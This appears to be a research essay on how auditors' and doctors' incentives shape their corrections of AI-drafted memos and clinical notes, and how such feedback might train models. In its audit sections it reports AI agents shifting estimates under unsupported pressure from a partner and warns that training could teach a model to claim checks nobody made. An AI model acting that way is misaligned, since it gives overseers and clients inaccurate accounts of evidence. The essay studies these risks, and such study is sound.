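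Clients mainly influence the figures, and inspectors influence, among other things, how much auditors write. An auditor can therefore give in to both, for example by accepting a doubtful estimate and then writing three pages to defend it. Inspection also discourages leniency, because inspectors look for doubtful estimates with thin support. Nobody appears to have measured how much of a typical file auditors write only for inspectors.

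### Biased estimates that people seemed to believe

An auditor who goes easy on a client may not realize it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals often fail to notice how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested related ideas in three experiments.

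The first involved 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a sports shop sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income for the current year. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, and those working for an investor in 21%. Those working for the company also valued the disputed items somewhat more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

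The other two experiments tested whether people believed their own biased judgements. Each had 112 participants, who were members of the public recruited mostly around two universities in Pittsburgh. In groups of four, they played the buyer of a company, the seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same report on the company. The agents first advised their clients openly, then gave a private estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. A panel of accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of that figure.

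| Average private estimate | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Experiment 3 | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

The reward for accuracy did not remove the bias. The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they greatly underestimated the effect. In the second experiment, the sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. That adds up to $1 million, but the actual gap between the two groups was nearly $8 million. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

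Money did not seem to cause the bias. In the second experiment, some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and others hoped for further business from the client. Their private estimates did not differ significantly by type of pay. But each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the third experiment, everyone received a fixed fee, and getting to know the client first made no significant difference either.

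These results have several weaknesses as evidence about auditors:

- The professional auditors did not take part in the test of private estimates, and the $3 reward was small.
- Every agent could earn the reward, so the experiments cannot show whether it reduced the bias.
- The agents had already advised their clients and may have wanted to stay consistent with that advice.
- The auditors in the first experiment had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that closed after a criminal conviction, and they signed a consent form with "bias" in its title. Moore and colleagues think this made them more suspicious than usual.

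No participant faced punishment for a wrong answer. Moore and colleagues cite critics who argue that lawsuits and other outside accountability give real auditors enough reason to be accurate. Moore and colleagues reply that these threats are distant and uncertain while the client is close at hand, so the threats are unlikely to exactly offset the client's influence.

No one appears to have directly replicated the three experiments. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, closely repeated a related 2015 experiment on self-serving beliefs with a larger sample and did not reproduce its main findings. If anything, the beliefs were biased in the opposite direction. Sincere bias in auditors is plausible, but the evidence for it is far from settled.

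If this bias does occur, a developer cannot remove it by asking experts for their honest opinion, because the bias may be sincere. An auditor who has come to see a client's estimate as reasonable will say so in a private rating too, and will give reasons that sound professional because they are the auditor's real reasons. Paying raters for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare theirs with. Moore and colleagues could use a figure from professors who were on neither side of the sale. For many accounting estimates, the only people qualified to supply such a figure are other auditors, who work under the same pressures.

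### KPMG's revised bank files

In a case involving KPMG, another of the Big Four, the bias was conscious. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, set out the facts in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), and KPMG admitted them.

The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG made better inspection results a priority and hired a PCAOB official, who brought confidential inspection plans with him. In March 2016, a PCAOB employee who had just missed a promotion read out to a former colleague, who now worked at KPMG, the names of 13 of the firm's clients that the board planned to inspect.

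KPMG had already issued its reports on these audits, but the 45 days that auditing standards allowed for assembling the final file after a report had not yet ended. Staff from KPMG's national office went through the files of seven banks on the list and suggested edits, and the audit teams decided which ones to make. A partner hid the reason from the teams by telling them that this was part of a routine review of 35 banks.

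The inspectors had often criticised how KPMG audited banks' loan-loss allowances, the money banks set aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. This time they had no comments on the general allowance. They marked two of the revised audits as "positive quality events", meaning audits good enough that the PCAOB wanted to learn why they had succeeded. After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB instead inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in the allowance work at six. Because these were different banks, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the edits. But one of the partners involved had worried that, without another leak, deficiencies would return and be hard to explain.

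These professionals were optimising for the measure others judged them by, much as models do in specification gaming. KPMG had already issued the audit reports, so improving the files could not change the assurance investors had received. The SEC's order does not describe individual edits, and some may have recorded work the teams had actually done. Even those edits would have led inspectors to overestimate how well KPMG normally documented its audits.

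KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Courts later threw out the criminal convictions of several people involved, as Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reported, but that does not affect the facts KPMG admitted. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the government had conceded that it could not prove the leaked information was "property", as the fraud charges required.

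Most auditors never see an inspection list, but this extreme case shows a risk in using inspection results to choose training examples. A developer looking for exemplary audit files would naturally have picked the two "positive quality events" and found nothing in them to explain why they were so good.

Inspection standards may also change over time. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. George Kramer, the former PCAOB lawyer who wrote the article, doubts that all four firms improved so much at once. He suspects that the PCAOB's new board or the SEC removed some findings, but admits this is speculation because the process is confidential. If he is right, a file judged deficient in 2023 might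 have passed unchanged in 2025.

### Two corrections to one memo

The following memo is invented, with figures borrowed from one of Wang's test cases. A manufacturer has set aside $850,000 for customers who may not pay. Last year's rate of unpaid bills suggests $1,950,000. An AI tool drafts this:

> The allowance is $1,100,000 below our expectation. Management explained that two large customers have signed payment plans, and its receipts report shows that both are paying. We consider the allowance reasonable.

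One auditor compares the explanation with the bank statements and replaces the last sentence:

> The first customer's signed plan and payments on the bank statements support $550,000 of the difference. We have seen neither a signed plan nor a payment from the second customer. The evidence supports an allowance of $1,400,000, and the remaining $550,000 is an open question for management.

Another auditor leaves the conclusion alone and adds a sentence before it:

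> We discussed the allowance with management, considered contrary evidence, exercised professional scepticism and obtained sufficient appropriate evidence.

The correction based on the bank statements improves the evidence by replacing the client's own report with an independent source. It also shows the partner what is still missing, and it would lower the company's profit by $550,000 if management accepted the higher figure. The added sentence mentions no document that wasn't already in the draft and only makes the file look easier to defend. It satisfies both of the pressures on an auditor, since the client keeps its figure and the file appears more thorough.

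A careful inspector would probably not accept the sentence, because auditing standards require evidence to support management's explanations. It would help most with a reviewer who checks whether the file covers each required topic. The auditor may have done everything the sentence lists and may sincerely believe the allowance is reasonable.

The weaker correction would be easier for a model to learn because its wording fits almost any memo about any estimate and could recur hundreds of times in a training set. The better correction depends on a particular bank statement. If the model never received that statement, training on this correction could teach it to claim checks that nobody made. The grounded filter that Jeong and colleagues tested on medical notes would prevent this by removing the correction, but the training set would then lose the auditor's best work.

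### How AI agents handle audit work

AI agents already make some of the mistakes in the invented draft. Huang and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Modus Audit, gave 11 models 45 workpapers to complete. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, met every scoring criterion in 69% of its attempts, but it passed only 44% of the tasks on all eight tries. Agents sometimes relied on a receipts report prepared by the client when they should have used a bank statement. They also tended to complete a step with whatever information they had instead of noting that something was missing.

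The agents also over-documented their work, writing at length about how they had reached an answer, which made it harder to see what the evidence showed. This looks like the habit that inspection might encourage in people, but the study does not trace it to auditors' feedback, and language models are often wordy in other fields. The scoring rules, which auditors helped write, would not discourage it. They cover selected figures, calculations and conclusions, so an agent loses no points for extra text unless that text makes one of those wrong.

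Wang tested whether people can push an AI agent away from a well-supported estimate. Nine models worked on behalf of an audit associate. After a model gave its estimate, the partner in charge, a colleague or the client's finance chief told it that the figure was too high or too low, without offering new evidence.

When the finance chief asked for a lower estimate, which would make profits look better, the models lowered it in only 2 of 371 trials. Requests for a higher, more cautious estimate worked better if they came from inside the audit firm. The six models from OpenAI and Anthropic raised their figures in 25% of trials when the partner asked and 19% when the colleague did, compared with 4% after a neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate. For requests from the partner, the rate ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and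 Qwen3.8, nearly always moved their estimates up or down as the partner asked.

The pattern differs from that of human auditors, who often give way to clients. Training on feedback from cautious professionals could explain it, but general training in caution or in professional rules could explain it equally well. Wang did not investigate the cause. Whatever the cause, a partner's unsupported objection can change the agent's figure within a single conversation, before any developer collects the objection as training data.

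### What regulators ask reviewers to do

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has published the more detailed advice. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) says that reviewers of AI output should have the right expertise, apply professional scepticism and watch for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In one of its examples, a tool summarises the minutes of board meetings, and the auditor must still read the minutes. In another, a tool selects risky contracts for testing, and nobody has to check each selection. In both cases, the auditor records on the file how the tool was used. The human auditor remains as accountable as before, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026).

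This advice deals mainly with reviewers who miss errors, and less with those who read carefully and then make a change that suits the client or protects the audit file from criticism. Keeping reviewers accountable may even encourage protective changes, as it can when doctors sign AI-drafted notes. The guidance does suggest that firms fine-tuning a model may want to evaluate whether their training data is appropriate. They could then look for text that auditors added only for inspectors, though the FRC does not propose this.

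US rules are less specific. CalCPA, California's society of accountants, notes that recent PCAOB amendments cover technology-assisted analysis in general, not AI in particular. It also reports that firms use generative AI mostly for administrative and research tasks, including drafting memos. Auditors therefore probably often correct AI-drafted memos like the invented one.

Some tools already store auditors' feedback. *SARA* (2026) describes a system for auditing companies' sustainability reports, which clients typically revise three to six times. The system carries auditors' comments and verdicts forward to each new version. A developer could train a model on this feedback, but the evaluation of SARA covers only how well the system finds relevant passages, not whether the auditors' verdicts were right.

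No published study appears to have compared AI-drafted audit memos with the versions auditors signed, as researchers at Irvine did for medical notes. There is also no direct evidence that a model has learned leniency or over-documentation from auditors' corrections. Confidentiality makes both questions hard to study from outside the firms. Huang and colleagues could publish files only by inventing companies, and the only real audit data they used was privacy-protected statistics. The large audit firms hold both the drafts and the signed versions, so they could do the comparison themselves.

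## Testing for incentives in expert feedback and reducing their effect

To test whether payment or liability led an expert to change an AI draft, a researcher has to vary what happens to the document while keeping the expert the same, or find a place where a new rule has already done this. Researchers have run such experiments on medical treatment, court assessments and pollution audits. No one appears to have published one on corrections of AI drafts.

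### Changing only the consequences

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assess how likely offenders are to reoffend, often for one side in a court case. Prosecution experts might give higher scores because of who pays them, or prosecutors might pick experts who tend to score high. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues separated these explanations by assigning experts to a side. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts attended a two-day workshop, then returned weeks later to meet a real attorney and score the same four offender files for pay. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The research paper, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, reports a difference of up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow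 a normal distribution, the average prosecution expert would then score offenders higher than about 80% of the defence experts did.

Legal risk is harder to vary, because an experimenter can't plausibly threaten a doctor with a lawsuit. In *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?*, Daniels and Marneffe (2023) varied it by changing how the patient behaved. They showed 85 Belgian gynaecologists, obstetricians and orthopaedists four filmed consultations each. In one version the patient asked neutral questions, and in the other she asked for guarantees and doubted the doctor's experience. Her symptoms and the filmed doctor's words stayed the same. Participants then chose treatments from a list and estimated how likely the patient was to sue. When they perceived a high risk of a lawsuit, they chose 17 percentage points more defensive treatment.

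However, participants also rated the critical patients as much more anxious (4.99 against 3.21 on a seven-point scale). A doctor might order a scan to calm an anxious patient without thinking about a lawsuit. An experiment on notes could avoid this problem by keeping the patient the same and changing only one sentence about where the note will go.

Experiments on payment can use real money. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* explains the usual design. Participants decide how many services to give hypothetical patients. Under fee-for-service they earn more for each extra service, and under capitation (a fixed sum per patient) they earn less. In some versions, the experimenter gives less to a health charity whenever participants depart from the best treatment. In *Custom-made health-care* (Keser, Montmarquette and colleagues, 2020), each person in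 the physician's role treated patients under both systems and adjusted the care to the payment. Because the same people worked under both systems, the difference can't be explained by different kinds of people choosing salaried and fee-for-service jobs, a problem that weakens comparisons between real clinics. In a similar experiment on notes, the donation could depend on how quickly a colleague finds what she needs.

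Students are easier to recruit than doctors, but they may respond differently to incentives. Medical students react less to money than other students do, according to *Looking inside the lab*, a review of such experiments. In two studies described in *Performance Pay in Hospitals*, medical students and practising doctors all responded to payment, but in one study the doctors responded less. Students also haven't spent years writing for insurers, so a developer who uses practising doctors' edits should test practising doctors.

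### A two-group experiment

Suppose a developer takes AI-drafted notes from one pool and gives 100 to each of two groups of doctors. Both groups learn that a colleague who is taking over the patient will read the note. The second group also learns that the clinic will bill from it and that a court may use it. The first group adds qualifiers such as "likely" to 18% of its drafts, and the second to 30%. (These numbers are invented.)

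The difference is 12 points, and its 95% interval is

12 ± 1.96 × √(30 × 70 / n + 18 × 82 / n)

where n is the number of drafts in each group. At n = 100 the interval runs from about 0 to 24, so the message might have had almost no effect or doubled the rate. With 400 drafts per group, it narrows to about 6 to 18.

The formula assumes that the drafts are independent, but one cautious doctor may add "likely" to everything. If differences between doctors account for a tenth of the variation in whether a draft gets a qualifier, the intervals become wider.

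| Drafts per group | Doctors per group | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −4 to 28 |
| 400 | 10 | −1 to 25 |
| 400 | 40 | 4 to 20 |

Extra drafts from the same ten doctors add little, so most of the budget should go on recruiting more doctors.

The second group's message also combines billing and liability, which can push the use of "likely" in opposite directions. Four groups would separate the two effects: one told about neither, one told only about billing, one told only about liability, and one told about both.

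Even then, the experiment would probably underestimate the effect. American doctors know that clinics bill from notes, so they won't forget about billing just because the instructions don't mention it. It would be better to tell the first group that nobody will bill from the note and that the clinic will delete it after the handover, though those doctors would still keep any habits they had formed under old rules.

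More qualifiers aren't necessarily worse, either. The developer could plant overstatements in half of the drafts and check where the second group adds its extra qualifiers. If most are added to the planted overstatements, the prospect of a court case made the doctors read more carefully. If correct statements get them just as often, the qualifiers probably protect the doctor more than they inform the colleague.

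### Comparing countries and rules

Studying existing records costs less than running new experiments, but the records rarely isolate one incentive. *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking* (White, 2018) reports that Lance Downing and two colleagues compared the length of clinical notes written in Epic's software in several countries. American notes were on average four times as long as the others. Downing and his colleagues attribute the difference mainly to text that American doctors write for compliance and reimbursement.

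The difference in working time is much smaller. US clinicians spent 40.7 minutes a day on notes, compared with 30.7 elsewhere, according to ACEP Now's *U.S. Clinicians Spend More Time with EHR than Counterparts in Other Countries*. Automated tools such as templates supplied about 78% of note text in the US and 61% elsewhere, which would help explain how Americans write so much more in only a third more time. Holmgren, one of the researchers behind these figures, suggested that defensive documentation may also contribute.

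In *Comparing International Experiences With Electronic Health Records Among Emergency Medicine Physicians*, Garcia and Crenner (2022) interviewed six emergency physicians in Kansas and six surgeons near Oslo. The Americans raised financial influences on records 37 times and the Norwegians six times. The real difference may be larger, because the interviewer asked the Norwegians directly about problems the Americans had raised. The countries differ in payment, but they also differ in law. Norway compensates injured patients through a public scheme, so the comparison can't separate the effect of payment from that of liability. The two groups' medical training and specialties also differed.

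Software can also carry habits from one country to another. *Protecting healing relationships in the age of electronic health records*, a conference report, mentions anecdotes of over-documentation in British hospitals that had imported American systems, even though those hospitals don't bill most of their patients.

Countries with no-fault compensation offer a partial test of how liability affects clinical notes. In New Zealand, a public fund pays patients for treatment injuries, and they generally can't sue for compensation. Yet Lorenc and colleagues' review includes an account of defensive notes from there. Clinicians can still have reason to write defensively where lawsuits are rare, because they still face complaints and professional discipline. Similarly, in the United States in 2019, clinicians in the quarter of states with the highest malpractice payouts spent no more time on notes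 than clinicians elsewhere, except in the specialties with the highest malpractice risk, where they spent about three extra minutes a day.

A rule change within one country keeps more things constant, but the average can hide differences between clinicians. Epic Research found that notes grew longer on average after the 2021 billing reform, although about 40% of clinicians shortened theirs. The reform reached hospitals only in 2023, so researchers could use hospital notes from 2021 and 2022 as a comparison group. This would remove the effects of anything that changed in both settings, such as new software.

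### Checking recordings against signed notes

Recordings can show whether a note describes something that happened. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*, sent actors to 22 primary care practices in New Jersey. The doctors and nurse practitioners had agreed to the visits but didn't know which patients were actors. The actors secretly recorded 217 visits, and the researchers sorted each expected task into one of four categories: done and documented, done but not documented, documented but not done, or neither done nor documented.

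Halfway through, the clinicians received their results and a coaching call. Documentation of tasks they had not performed then fell slightly, from 18% to 16%, though there was no comparison group for the notes. Some of the drop may have come from clinicians doing more of what they wrote down, since they also performed 56% of expected care items, up from 46%. False entries in the review of systems did not clearly change.

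This method is expensive, and researchers who use it can lose participants, as Berdahl and colleagues did. They also found that individual residents documented similarly at two hospitals, although only one gave them human scribes. This suggests that documentation habits depended more on the doctor than on the hospital.

Sound recordings don't capture what a doctor sees. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe recorded simulated medication histories with 98% accuracy from video but 81% from sound alone. Its accuracy on the strength and form of a drug was 97% from video but 28% from sound alone. A checker with only the audio would therefore flag many true statements as unsupported.

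Notes can also omit things that were said during a visit. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* reviews one comparison in which notes captured only 31% of the advice on quitting smoking. A recording also can't show that a doctor added a true sentence only for an insurer.

### Tests on models

A developer can run the same kind of experiment on a model for much less money. The developer gives the model the same transcript many times and changes only a line about the payer, such as "the insurer pays by the visit" or "the clinic has a fixed budget". If the model describes the illness as more severe when the insurer pays by the visit, its wording depends on how the clinic is paid. Another pair of prompts could say either that patients can sue or that a public fund compensates them.

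The line must not reveal anything else about the patient. "Medicare", for example, suggests someone over 65, who may need a different note. The developer also needs to know how much the notes vary after an irrelevant change, such as a new street name for the clinic.

A model could pass this test and still have learned a billing habit. If the clinicians it learned from stressed severity in all their notes, regardless of each patient's insurance, the model may do the same whatever the prompt says about payment.

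Comparing a model trained on the suspect edits with one trained without them can reveal such a habit. Jeong and colleagues did this for edits that the record didn't support, and a developer could do the same for edits that seem to serve an insurer. Removing edits also leaves less text to learn from, so the developer should train a third model with the same number of other edits removed at random.

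It is hard to decide which edits serve an insurer, but the two-group experiment doesn't require the developer to do so. The developer could train one model on corrections by doctors who heard only about the colleague, and another on corrections by doctors who also heard about billing and the court. If the developer assigned doctors and drafts at random and repeated the training several times, a consistent difference between the models would come from the message. This would take thousands of drafts rather than hundreds.

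In each of these tests, the developer should measure accuracy, length, certainty and billed severity separately.

| Quality | How to measure it | Why it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of statements that the recording or chart supports, and number of important facts missing | True text written for an insurer counts as accurate |
| Length | Words per note | A longer note may contain facts the next doctor needs |
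| Certainty | Hedges on confirmed findings, and firm statements about unconfirmed ones | A simple count of hedges treats justified caution as a fault |
| Billed severity | Codes assigned by people who don't know which model wrote the note | Fuller capture of real illness also raises it |

If billed severity and note length rise while the number of missing facts stays the same, the model has probably learned to write for payment. If fewer facts are missing too, the extra severity may just reflect a more complete note. Scoring the model's notes on agreement with doctors' own notes can't replace these measures. Jeong and colleagues warn that such scores may fail to penalise details that match the doctor's text but have no support in the model's input.

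### Remedies

Most of the possible remedies are untested on AI feedback.

| Remedy | Tried so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the reason for each edit | In research interviews, but apparently not to select training data | Experts' time |
| Separating clinical from billing text | Only proposed | Two texts to write and keep consistent |
| Reviewers with different incentives | On pollution audits in India | Extra experts and repeat checks |
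| Labelling the intended reader | Only proposed | Experts must write separately for each reader |
| Judging by outcomes | Proposed for choosing AI scribes | Large samples and long waits |

Asking doctors to explain each edit takes time, and they have little reason to be frank. A doctor who makes five edits in each of 20 notes a day and takes ten seconds to explain each one spends about 17 minutes on explanations, though she probably adopted the scribe to save time. If she selects "in case of a lawsuit", a patient's lawyer may later ask for that record, and "for billing" could interest an insurer.

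Honest answers can be wrong too, just as auditors may be biased without realizing it. Murrie and Boccaccini sent the forensic experts their scores afterwards, yet the experts still thought others were more vulnerable to bias. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that public employees suspected private practitioners and older experts suspected younger ones. Asking who needs the new sentence might work better, since a doctor can answer "the coder" without admitting to anything.

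The second remedy is to put the text for insurers in a separate part of the note. Katta, Strouphauer and colleagues (2023), in *Practice Efficiency in Dermatology*, repeat the advice that every part of a note should serve billing, legal protection or continuity of care. A developer could ask doctors to sort text by these purposes, then train the clinical model only on the text that serves continuity of care. Downing and colleagues would go further and change the billing rules so that doctors could write only the essentials.

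But many sentences, such as a record of physical therapy before an operation, serve more than one purpose. Doctors who are unsure where such a sentence belongs will probably write it in both parts. If the two parts disagree about how ill the patient was, an insurer can use the difference to refuse payment.

Using reviewers with different incentives is the best-supported method, although none of the evidence comes from AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hire and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and had a technical agency repeat some of the readings. In the second year, they also tied pay to accuracy. Under the usual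 system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do so. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they couldn't tell which ones mattered most. A developer could copy the arrangement by paying outside doctors a flat fee to review edits and having others check a sample. Paying them for each fault they find would create a new incentive to find faults. Their reviews would be harder to check than the audits in Gujarat, where the agency could measure the pollution again, because no instrument can measure whether "likely" was the right word. Outside doctors may also share the habits of the doctors they review, or remove a detail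 because they don't know the local clinic.

Dai and colleagues propose a cheaper form of review, in which health systems would stop doctors from accepting AI drafts automatically, require them to actively review diagnoses and billing elements, and compare randomly chosen recordings with signed notes. Active review should catch careless errors, but the same doctor does the reviewing under the same payment rules.

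A developer could label each training text with its intended reader, such as "for the next doctor", "for the insurer" or "for the patient", then ask the model for the version a user needs. Adding labels to old notes would achieve little, because doctors wrote those notes for all of these readers at once. The developer would need texts that experts had written for different readers, such as handover messages and appeals to insurers. A clinic could also misuse the labels by asking for the insurer's version of every note.

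Measuring outcomes avoids the need to judge wording. Dai and colleagues advise clinicians to judge vendors' claims by clinical and operational results, not by higher billing levels. For a note, a useful outcome might be whether the next doctor missed a planned test. If this happens after 2% of visits and better notes would reduce it to 1.5%, a trial would need about 11,000 visits with each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The developer would also have to avoid outcomes that depend on billing codes, because these would bring the incentive back into the measure.

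All of these remedies risk removing caution a patient needs. In the two-group example, a developer who deleted every qualifier the second group added would remove 30 per 100 drafts to get rid of about 12. Doctors would have added the other 18 anyway. A safer rule would delete "likely" only where the evidence has settled the question, and keep it for a patient whose B12 result is pending.
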